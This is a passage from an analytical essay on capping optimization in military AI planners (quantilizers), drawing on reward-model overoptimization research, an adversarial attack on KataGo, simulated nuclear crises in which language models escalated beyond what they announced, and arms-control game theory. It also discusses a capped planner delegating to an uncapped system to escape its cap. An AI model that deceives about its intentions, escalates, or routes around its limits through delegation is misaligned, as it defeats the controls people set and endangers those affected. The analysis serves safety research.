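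Sriraman and Block also proved that plain best-of-n is close to the best possible rule if n is well chosen. They expect it to remain the more popular method wherever a decline at large n is not a concern. The cap therefore protects against searching too hard, but does not beat an opponent that chooses n well. Their win rate also compares plans with ordinary plans, not with an enemy's, and counts a slightly worse plan and a disastrous one as equal losses.

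Softer selection had a modest effect in the robot tasks. Khattar and colleagues had the software choose randomly among all 75 candidates, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, the best setting raised safe completion to 52.2 percent, from 47.8 percent when the software always took the top-scoring candidate. When object positions contained errors, the gain was about one percentage point. Unlike a quantilizer, this method sets no strict limit on how often it may choose a rare action.

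### Superhuman Go programs with a weakness

The errors discussed so far come from imperfect models, but an opponent can also search for them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to attack KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacking programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

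The attackers won by steering KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues then attacked versions of KataGo trained against such attacks and found that the underlying weakness remained.

Elo ratings and contest functions give each side a single strength, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. The Go results don't fit this pattern, because the attackers beat KataGo and KataGo beats human experts, but a good human player would presumably beat the attackers, which don't play Go well. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents did not imply strength against an opponent that searched for weaknesses.

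This is a problem for both capped and uncapped planners. A maximizer may have the stronger plan against a typical enemy and still make a disastrous mistake in a position an enemy has prepared. A quantilizer that ranks plans with the same evaluation is prone to the same mistake, and its published doctrine may make it easier to study. Picking at random from the top tenth helps only if most of those plans avoid the weakness.

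The capped side can also exploit weaknesses in its opponent. Finding the weakness in KataGo took an automated search for strange play, which a planner confined to doctrine could not have carried out. But people can learn the attack, so once someone had found it, officers could write it into their doctrine, and a quantilizer could then choose it.

Wang and colleagues could train their attack against KataGo itself. An enemy in war may not have that opportunity, because it would need a copy of the planner or a close substitute. The attack's success against other Go programs suggests that a substitute might be good enough.

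### Restraint in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously and picked from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Most games ended in a knockout, and the others went to whichever side was ahead at the end. Some scenarios had a deadline that the players knew about.

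| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. It lost every such game against another model, despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. Payne attributes these losses to its opponents believing its signals and concluding that they could safely escalate. At low levels of conflict, Claude usually did what it had announced, but at higher levels most of its actions went further than it had announced.

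When games had a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated much further. On a scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. Its reputation for restraint now helped it, because opponents kept forecasting that it would hold back. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

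Restraint did not always fail. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for the full 40 turns, while two copies of Claude reached a knockout in seven. Fixed restraint did badly mainly against opponents that had noticed it and were willing to escalate. This supports the worry that an adaptive opponent will exploit a predictable limit. The evidence is weak, however, because GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline against other models. Payne also could not separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

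The tournament is weaker evidence about quantilizers because GPT-5.2 had no base distribution and no fixed q. Its restraint disappeared under pressure, whereas a cap built into the software would have stayed in place. A cap also restricts how a planner selects plans without limiting how forceful they are. If doctrine calls for retaliation, a quantilizer will often retaliate, so its opponents would have no reason to treat it as passive.

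Language models also cannot simply stand in for human staff. No model in Payne's tournament chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. A quantilizer that took its base distribution from such models would multiply the models' rate of harm rather than that of human officers.

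The win rates also don't show how much destruction a win involved. In two games, GPT-5.2 annihilated Gemini with an all-out nuclear attack after the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's less extreme choice to the maximum.

### A competent adversary also corrects its errors

The uncapped side can reduce random error in its scores by running each plan through the war game many times and averaging the results. If the error in a single run has a standard deviation of 10, averaging 100 runs reduces that to 1. The best of a million plans would then have a true strength of about 148, almost as high as with perfect scores. Averaging does not remove errors that occur in every run, such as the trucks that never run out of fuel.

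A planner can also discount its least reliable scores. Suppose plan A scores 120 with a typical error of 5, while plan B scores 140 with a typical error of 20, perhaps because nobody has tried anything like it. With the same doctrinal plans as before, the formula for normal errors gives an expected true strength of 116 for A and 108 for B, so a planner that corrects for error chooses A. If the typical error were the same for every plan, the correction would lower the high scores but leave the ranking unchanged.

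In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tried this with language models. They trained a small network to predict how the reward model internally represents typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the answer's score. They tested the method with up to 512 candidate answers per question. The table gives the share of correct answers.

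| Test | Score alone: best result, then result at n = 512 | Score with the correction: best result, then result at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The correction prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, which also supplied the network's training data, but much less of it on BigBench-Hard. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model did better than the correction, with 22.1 percent correct at n = 512. An adversary's corrections may therefore fail in unfamiliar situations, and a wider search is most likely to lead it into those.

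Better data should make the score itself more reliable. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much optimization a reward model can support when it is trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. In the paper's mathematical model, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, and searching harder than the data support adds nothing. To benefit fully from searching a million plans instead of a thousand, a side would need about 1,000 times as many comparisons, or up to a million times as many if it used the method in the paper's proof that the gain is achievable.

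Their experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this pattern closely, although for the smallest reward models a gain proportional to log M fits almost equally well. The mathematical model treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others. A planner that could generalize from plans it had tested to similar ones would need less data.

The cap's advantage may therefore shrink as simulators improve and the uncapped side learns how far to trust them. The capped side can use the same corrections to rank its own plans, but it has less to gain because it overestimates them by less. If both sides scored plans perfectly, the capped side would bear the full loss of plan quality from the cap.

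An adversary that gives lower scores to unfamiliar plans also partly adopts a cap of its own. However, it has a military reason to correct only the errors that affect its chance of winning, and predicting battles more accurately does not reduce harms that its formula leaves out.

The corrections are also likely to improve unevenly. Armies can check a simulator's estimates of fuel use and missile accuracy in peacetime exercises. They have far less evidence about how an enemy government will respond to a surprise attack, so errors there may persist long after the rest of the simulator is accurate.

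## How a capped planner could be built for a contest

A quantilizer sets its odds of taking each action without accounting for an enemy that learns those odds and prepares for them. Designers can keep the cap but replace the ranking with a calculation that assumes the opponent will adapt.

### The capped minimax strategy

The 1/q bound on unspecified harm holds for any planner that never chooses a plan more than 1/q times as often as staff would. Among the mixtures of plans that meet this condition, the quantilizer does best against a fixed forecast. The *capped minimax strategy* is the mixture with the highest chance of winning when the enemy plays its best response to it. It has the same bound on unspecified harm as a quantilizer with the same q.

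If w(a, b) is the chance that plan *a* wins when the enemy has made preparation *b*, the problem is to find the odds Q(a) that make a number *v* as large as possible, under two conditions:

- Each Q(a) lies between 0 and p(a)/q, and together they add up to 1.
- For every preparation b, Σ Q(a) × w(a, b) is at least v.

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that ordinary software can solve for thousands of plans.

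John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides may randomize. It states that a player can secure the same expected payoff whether it or its opponent must first reveal the probabilities of its moves. This payoff is the *value* of the game. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for games in which each side picks from a finite set of vectors and the payoff is linear in each side's choice.

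A capped game fits this description. If two mixtures stay within the ceiling, so does any average of them, and every capped mixture is an average of finitely many extreme ones. We can treat each extreme mixture as a single plan, and the theorem then applies as usual.

The capped game therefore has its own value, and the *loss from the cap* is the value of the uncapped game minus the value of the capped one. Both values already assume that the enemy plays its best response, so the enemy cannot increase this loss by studying the planner. The loss shrinks or stays the same as q gets smaller. The theorem applies here to the chance of winning, where the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. Escalation can harm both sides, so the theorem gives no such value for it.

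### A game with two plans

Suppose doctrine contains two plans, A and B, and staff choose A in 80 percent of operations and B in 20 percent. The enemy can prepare for only one of them. Either plan wins with probability 0.2 if the enemy prepared for it and 0.8 if not.

If the planner chooses A with probability *x*, it wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6*x* when the enemy prepares for A, and 0.2 + 0.6*x* when the enemy prepares for B. The lower of these two probabilities is highest at *x* = 0.5, where both equal 0.5, so the value without a cap is a win probability of 0.5.

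The cap limits the probability of choosing B to 0.2/q. When q is above 0.4, this limit is below one half, so the planner must choose A more than half the time. The enemy therefore prepares for A, and the planner wins with probability 0.2 + 0.12/q. The table compares this strategy with an ordinary quantilizer that expects the enemy to prepare for A, which would be the enemy's sensible choice against human staff.

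| q | Capped minimax: share of B | Capped minimax: guaranteed chance of winning | Quantilizer: share of B | Quantilizer: forecast chance | Quantilizer: chance once the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.32 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.44 | 40% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.5 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.5 | 100% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

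The capped planner is as strong as an uncapped one when q is 0.4 or less. At q = 0.4, its expected unspecified cost is at most 2.5 times what staff would incur against the same enemy. In general, the planner loses no strength if the uncapped minimax mixture gives no plan more probability than the cap allows. This condition is easier to meet when the mixture is spread over several plans, as minimax strategies often are, and harder when it relies on a plan that officers rarely use. If staff chose B only 1 percent of the time, q would have to be 0.02 or less.

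The quantilizer does just as well down to q = 0.4, but below that, optimizing harder makes it weaker. At q = 0.2 it always chooses B, and its exploitability is 0.3. All of that loss comes from the forecast. The capped minimax strategy with the same q still wins half the time, and a maximizer that used the same forecast would lose just as much. The opposite forecast does damage at higher values of q. A quantilizer that expects the enemy to prepare for B always chooses A once q is 0.8 or less, and it wins only 20 percent of the time after the enemy adapts, which is worse than imitating staff.

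### A third plan that doctrine lacks

The example can also include a plan C, which no officer has ever proposed and which wins with probability 0.7 whatever the enemy prepares. An uncapped planner always chooses C. No mixture of plans does better, because A and B each win with probability 0.5 against an enemy that prepares for each of them half the time.

The capped planner cannot reach C at any q, however small, just as it cannot reach plan 101. It therefore cannot get above 0.5, and the cap lowers its result by at least 0.2.

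Plans like C occur in games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about inventive programs, reports that the poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with aggressive "overbets" that top players did not use at the time. It concludes that programs trained on rewards can find strategies that no human has used before.

### Programs tied to human play in Diplomacy

In a real campaign, the planner would not be given the probabilities of winning. Ito and colleagues analyse a program that starts without them and learns by playing repeatedly against an adversary that has seen all its past moves. By the constants in their proof, such a program would have to play more than 130 rounds of the two-plan game before it was guaranteed even one win. A state doesn't fight that many campaigns, so its planner would have to learn in simulation.

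Game researchers have trained and tested programs this way while tying them to human play. The main work dates from 2021 and 2022 and uses *regularization*, which subtracts a penalty from the program's score when its behaviour departs from a reference. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first trained a model to imitate people. Their search then maximized:

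expected score − λ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitation model)

A large weight λ keeps the program close to human play, and λ = 0 removes the penalty.

Researchers tested the method in "no-press" Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe, all moving at once and without talking. Against six copies of the imitation model, the program with λ = 0.1 scored 1.4 times as much as the model itself and predicted human moves about equally well. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent more than searches without a penalty. In a mixed pool of eight programs, the penalized search scored 32.9 percent and the unpenalized search 31.3 percent. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

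Even the searches without a penalty considered at most 30 moves per player, drawn from the moves the imitation model rated most likely. So every version in effect had a doctrinal list, and the experiment compared ways of choosing from it.

Jacob and colleagues also proved a theorem about something similar to the strength a planner loses by being capped. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, players who use the method end up close to minimax play. The error depends on λ, the weight of the penalty, and a lighter penalty allows a smaller error.

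Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added training through self-play and produced two versions of a program called Diplodocus. When it plans, Diplodocus assumes that other players vary in how closely they follow human habit. It gives human habit little weight in choosing its own moves (λ = 0.0001 after the first turn). In a tournament of 200 games, 62 people played in groups of six against one program, without knowing which player it was. With seven players in each game, an equal share of the points would be about 14 percent.

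| Program | Training | Average score (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but with a lighter minimum penalty | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation model | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 |

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that these margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or even BRBot. Its lead over DORA is clearer, but DORA had earlier reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, also without human data. With seven players, success depends on anticipating people and cooperating with some of them, and a program trained without human games does this badly. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the program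 they would most like to cooperate with. The case for staying near human habits is therefore stronger in a coalition war than in a fight between two states.

The tournament is weak evidence about caps. Under this kind of penalty, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to p(a) × exp(expected score/λ), where p(a) is the action's probability under the imitation model. If scores run from 0 to 1, no action can become more than exp(1/λ) times as likely as it is under that model. That limit is about 22,000 for λ = 0.1 and has more than 4,000 digits for λ = 0.0001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a limit of 10, which would require a λ of about 0.43. The human players were also anonymous and, unlike an enemy with a copy of the planner, could not study the program between games.

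### Stratego and the moving reference point

Stratego is closer to a war between two states. Two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces and try to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained without any human games. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on an online platform and over 97 percent of its games against older programs.

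DeepNash's training also penalizes departures from a reference strategy, but its designers, Perolat and colleagues, keep replacing the reference. They illustrate the method with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one player wins if the coins match. The minimax strategy is to show each side half the time. If training starts from a reference that shows heads 99.9 percent of the time, the first round ends with one player showing heads 90 percent of the time and the other 26 percent, and a good opponent could exploit both. The designers then make these strategies the new reference and train again. They prove that repeating this leads to minimax play.

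The method removes the weakness that a fixed reference causes, but also the tie to the original behaviour. Designers who want the safety that comes from human habits have to keep doctrine as the reference and accept whatever weakness results.

DeepNash reached expert level but did not surpass the best people. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which did surpass them and was trained for a few thousand dollars. Over three weeks, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned extra money for each win or draw.

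This is good evidence that a fixed strategy can withstand an opponent who adapts, provided it randomizes well. During training, a penalty pulled Ataraxos towards random moves, and its designers gradually weakened the penalty. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but lost most of its randomness and often became easy to exploit. A planner that draws its variety from doctrine could also become predictable and exploitable at a very small q, as the quantilizer in the two-plan game does.

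Playing one champion over 20 games is a milder test than the automated search that beat KataGo. Sokota and colleagues also limit their claim to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators, which is not yet possible for campaign planning.

More recent work suggests that an uncapped side can do without elaborate regularization towards human play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a two-player strategy game with hidden information. It learned through self-play, with rewards based only on wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

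None of these teams capped a program's probability of choosing each move at a fixed multiple of the human probability and then trained an opponent to exploit the program. Such an experiment would directly measure how much the cap weakens the program. A game like Stratego would suit it because a large archive of human games is available.

### Which adversaries regularization guards against

Theorems in two papers give another reason to penalize departures from a reference. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that the best policy under such a penalty is also the best against an adversary that changes the rewards. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that programs that earn a bonus for randomness maximize a lower bound on performance under some changes to the rewards and to the way the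 environment responds.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out exactly which changes to the rewards the guarantee covers. Suppose the adversary lowers the reward of action *a* by Δ(a), where a negative number means a rise. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight λ, the program gets at least its penalized score if, in every situation:

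Σ p(a) × exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1

If the adversary lowers some rewards and raises none, the sum is above 1, so the guarantee does not cover an adversary that makes ten doctrinal plans worse and leaves the other 90 alone. The planner can get a weaker guarantee by treating part of the damage as a loss common to all plans, but that part can be large.

The condition also allows for much less harm from rare disasters than the quantilizer's budget does. Even if the adversary raises every other reward without limit, it can lower the reward of plan a by at most λ × ln(1/p(a)). The table assumes λ = 10 points and a quantilizer budget of k = 1.

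| How often staff choose the plan | Largest harm the penalty's guarantee allows for | Largest harm the quantilizer's budget allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 times | 46 | 100 |
| Once in a million times | 138 | 1,000,000 |

A Kullback–Leibler penalty thus suits a planner whose scores contain moderate errors, and a strict ceiling suits one that might cause a catastrophe. Brekelmans and colleagues show that weakening the penalty to make the planner stronger also shrinks the set of changes that the guarantee covers.

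Ito and colleagues (2026) analyse a program that also uses a regularizer favouring randomness, but their guarantee holds against any adaptive adversary. If no single plan is as good as the best mixture, the program's total shortfall stays below a constant however long it plays. But they measure that shortfall against what a planner without randomness could secure, which is only 0.2 in the two-plan game. The program's accumulated experience also gradually outweighs the regularizer, so the regularizer does not permanently tie the program to human behaviour.

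### Four ways to recover strength or safety

Designers could add new plans to the base distribution. A red team, which thinks like the enemy and looks for unusual ideas, might propose plan C. Suppose the designers give C a base probability of 5 percent and reduce the probabilities of A and B in proportion. With q = 0.1, the planner can then choose C half the time and raise its guaranteed chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. An enemy would also find it harder to learn the plans from a published manual.

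The objection is that C has no track record. If A and B each do 1 unit of unspecified harm and C does 100, the planner's average harm rises from 1 to 50.5. The 1/q bound still holds, but the base distribution's average harm is now 5.95, which the designers could not learn from records of past operations. They chose the 5 percent instead of observing how often people use C, so it lacks the evidence that made human behaviour worth trusting. If they cautiously chose 0.1 percent, the planner could choose C at most one time in 100, and its chance of winning would rise by just 0.002. If the red team finds its plans with an uncapped search, the designers also add the maximizer's ideas to the list.

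A second remedy is to measure the harm from ordinary plans again, this time against a strong simulated enemy. Designers would train the enemy to play its best response to the planner, run the staff's usual plans against it, and have umpires record the harm. This estimates the average harm used in the bound. Umpires can recognize harm when they see it, so nobody has to write a formula for it. The designers would have to repeat this for each q they considered, because the enemy's best response depends on q.

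The simulated enemy must be sophisticated enough, because one that reasons one step too few could make ordinary plans look much safer than they are. Gallego and colleagues tested learning programs in the game of chicken, where both players do worst if neither gives way. One program predicted its opponent's next move from the frequency of past moves, and an adaptive learning algorithm exploited it. Another program, which assumed its opponent was modelling it in turn, outperformed the same algorithm.

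Even a sophisticated wargame can include only the measures its designers thought of, and a real enemy will hide its best measures until war. Umpires may also misjudge how an ally would react. Still, better measurement is dangerous only if operators respond to a reassuring result by lowering q.

Operators could also lower q only under threat, perhaps using q = 0.5 in peacetime and q = 0.1 in war. The planner would then run the higher risk only when defeat was a real possibility. But an enemy can provoke the change with a staged mobilization or a false alarm. In the two-plan game, if an enemy frightens an ordinary quantilizer into moving from q = 0.4 to q = 0.2 and then prepares for B, the quantilizer's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The same change in q would neither hurt nor help a capped minimax planner.

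A crisis is also a bad time to lower q, because a mistake is then most likely to start a wider war, and because the planner makes many decisions in quick succession, so the factors of 1/q can multiply. A rule for lowering q should therefore require a commander's decision, evidence that the enemy cannot easily fake, and a calculation showing that the lower q would improve the worst case.

The fourth remedy is to cap only the dangerous classes of action. According to MIRI, Taylor described a version of this called "targeted-impact" quantilization, which keeps a quantilizer's impact low within a chosen domain without requiring low impact overall. An armed force might cap decisions about nuclear forces, neutral borders and strikes near cities, and let software optimize fuel deliveries and repair schedules freely. If plan C used only uncapped classes of action, the planner could choose it and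 win 70 percent of the time.

Unlike the plain 1/q bound, a partial cap requires someone to list the dangerous classes of action in advance, and a maximizer working in the uncapped classes will tend to find whatever the list missed. For example, a fuel schedule that empties an ally's reserves may look like routine logistics. Actions that are harmless one at a time can also be dangerous in combination, and an enemy that knows the list can put the danger in an uncapped class. Partial caps make most sense where the uncapped actions are easy to reverse and have little effect outside the force itself.

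### Handing over to an uncapped system

All these designs rely on the capped planner doing the planning itself, but its plan may hand part of the work to another system that has no cap. As MIRI explains, a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer only if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution.

An army that already uses planning software could plausibly delegate decisions to it. Suppose 10 percent of doctrinal plans leave the choice of targets to an uncapped program. Because that program finds stronger options, these plans may well fill the top 10 percent of the ranking, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then delegate every time. The capped minimax strategy has the same ceiling, so it could also delegate every time. The 1/q bound limits the resulting harm only to a multiple of the harm these plans would do if staff used them against the same enemy. If officers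 have so far delegated only in exercises, nobody knows how much harm that would be.

Designers could remove from the base distribution every plan that delegates to another system. But in missile defence, people may be too slow to do the work themselves, so the capped side would give up a capability it needs. It is also hard to say which tools count as planners, since even a program that finds the shortest supply route is a narrow maximizer. A workable rule might allow delegation for tasks with a fixed list of permitted actions and forbid it wherever the other system can propose plans of its own.

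The base distribution can change even if the capped planner never delegates. If officers adopt plans suggested by uncapped software, designers who update the base distribution from recent operations will include those plans, weighted by how often officers accepted them. Freezing the base distribution at an earlier point would prevent this, but its plans would gradually become outdated.

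## Whether rivals would agree to limit optimization

A capped planner faces an uncapped enemy only if the enemy's government has decided against a cap. The fourth premise of the case against capping is that the enemy's government will always decide this way, because each side gains by removing its cap and neither can force the other to keep one. But a government gains only if the advantage from removing its cap is larger than the harm it causes itself by doing so.

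### A game with two choices

Suppose two governments with equal forces each decide whether to cap their planners' optimization. If only one leaves its planner uncapped, it gains *a* and the other loses *a*. The size of *a* depends on how much the cap weakens a planner and how often the side with weaker plans loses. Each uncapped planner also causes each side *s* more harm than a capped one would, for example through accidental escalation. If neither government caps its planner, the advantages cancel and each side loses 2*s*.

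| Our result | Rival keeps its cap | Rival removes its cap |
|---|---|---|
| We keep our cap | 0 | −a − s |
| We remove our cap | a − s | −2s |

Removing our cap changes our result by a − s in both columns, so the right choice doesn't depend on what we expect the rival to do.

- **If a is below s, each side caps itself without a treaty.** With a = 0.5 and s = 1, a government that removed its cap while its rival kept one would end up at −0.5 instead of zero.
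- **If a is above s, both sides remove their caps.** With a = 3 and s = 1, each ends up at −2, although both would prefer the zero they would get from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Either case could apply to military planners. In the earlier game with plans A and B, a capped minimax planner with q = 0.4 won as often as an uncapped one, so a is zero and any shared harm is a reason to keep the cap. When plan C, which doctrine lacked, was added, the capped planner won less often than the uncapped one, and the governments would then have to weigh that disadvantage against s.

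It also matters who suffers the harm, because a self-interested government counts only its own share. Suppose that a government that removes its cap loses 5 and its rival loses 1. With a = 3, both governments keep their caps. If the government instead loses 1 and its rival loses 5, both remove their caps and each loses 6. Civilian deaths therefore encourage restraint when they discredit the attacker, but damage that falls mainly on the enemy does not.

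Governments act on the advantage they expect to gain, and the optimizer's curse makes an uncapped planner's best plan look better than it is. If the true advantage a is 0.5 but both governments believe it is 3, both remove their caps and lose 2 each, whereas with correct estimates they would have kept their caps.

### When fear matters more than gain

The game also assumes that one side's loss equals the other's gain, but a government may care much more about avoiding conquest than about conquering. Suppose that being the only uncapped side is worth 0.5, being the only capped side is worth −3, and s is still 1.

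| Our result | Rival keeps its cap | Rival removes its cap |
|---|---|---|
| We keep our cap | 0 | −4 |
| We remove our cap | −0.5 | −2 |

Now the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by abandoning it alone, but a race that neither side wants is stable for the same reason. With these numbers, a government should keep its cap only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too.

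Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, discuss *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting an agreed limit. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that these measures could be used first. The measures might be enough if both governments mainly fear being the only one with a cap on optimization, since they would then need reassurance. If a government instead hopes to win by removing its cap, as in a prisoner's dilemma, openness alone will not stop it, and some form of punishment is needed.

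### Repetition and undetected cheating

Rivals that face each other year after year can punish cheating. Suppose both governments agree to keep their caps, and each will permanently remove its own cap if it discovers that the other has cheated. If discovery takes T rounds, a cheater gains a − s in each of those rounds and loses 2s in every later round. It would have received zero in every round if both governments had kept the agreement.

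The *discount factor* δ is the value a government places on a result in the next round, relative to the same result now. Cheating does not pay if:

(a − s) × (1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹) ≤ 2s × (δᵀ + δᵀ⁺¹ + …)

Adding up both series and multiplying by 1 − δ gives (a − s) × (1 − δᵀ) ≤ 2s × δᵀ, so restraint holds only if:

δᵀ ≥ (a − s) / (a + s)

The table shows the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint when s = 1.

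| Rounds before discovery (T) | a = 3 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Slow discovery can thus ruin an agreement that would otherwise hold. Designers can help by reducing what each side gives up under the cap, since a smaller a lets the agreement hold despite longer delays.

The discount factor must also account for the chance that the rivalry ends. If each round carries a 10 percent chance of a war that ends it permanently, δ can be no higher than 0.9. With a = 3, restraint then holds only if the delay is six rounds or fewer.

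War is the hardest case, because it may be over before anyone detects the cheating. A government could keep the cap on its AI's optimization through years of peace and remove it just before an attack. If the war lasts six weeks and detection takes six months, the threat of punishment deters cheating only if the victim would survive with enough power to carry it out. Each side could keep an uncapped planner in reserve and switch to it as soon as fighting starts. That would let the victim respond sooner, but it would also make cheating easier and give each side a reason to suspect the other.

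Permanent punishment is also dangerous when the evidence is poor. A side that loses a battle to an unusually clever plan cannot easily tell whether the enemy cheated or got lucky, and one false alarm would end the agreement. Punishing for a few rounds and then returning to restraint would limit the damage from mistakes, but it would deter cheating less.

Harsher punishment can make up for some delay. Fujimoto and Benz describe *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) under which states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. If sabotage lowered a cheater's payoff by another 4 per round, the threshold for a = 3 and T = 10 would fall from 0.93 to 0.87. The game leaves out the risk that sabotage would start the war the cap was supposed to help prevent.

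### What a race model adds

A government can loosen a cap by degrees, for example by lowering q. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

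Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. The trailing team can win only by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than the size of the lead. It will do so if it values its own riskier victory more than the leader's safer one. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below the lead divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader picks a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

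Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities increases the danger in this model. Suppose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and e = 1. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. When both capabilities are public, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. Adding teams also increases the danger, and with four uninformed teams the chance of disaster is 75 percent.

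The information here differs from that in the repeated game, where faster discovery supports restraint. Knowing that a rival has kept its cap removes a reason to drop one's own, but exact knowledge of the rival's strength shows how much safety one must give up to beat it. Ideally, an inspection should confirm that the cap is in place and reveal little else, which is hard for any verification method to do.

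The model describes a race that one team wins permanently. That is closer to a single decisive war than to a long rivalry, so the model probably overstates the pressure on states that expect to compete for decades.

### The dispute over racing

The Department of War's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment amounts, in the game's terms, to a claim that a is greater than s. If that is right, a government does worst when it alone has a cap, even if it would prefer mutual restraint. Other American officials have reasoned similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called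 a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

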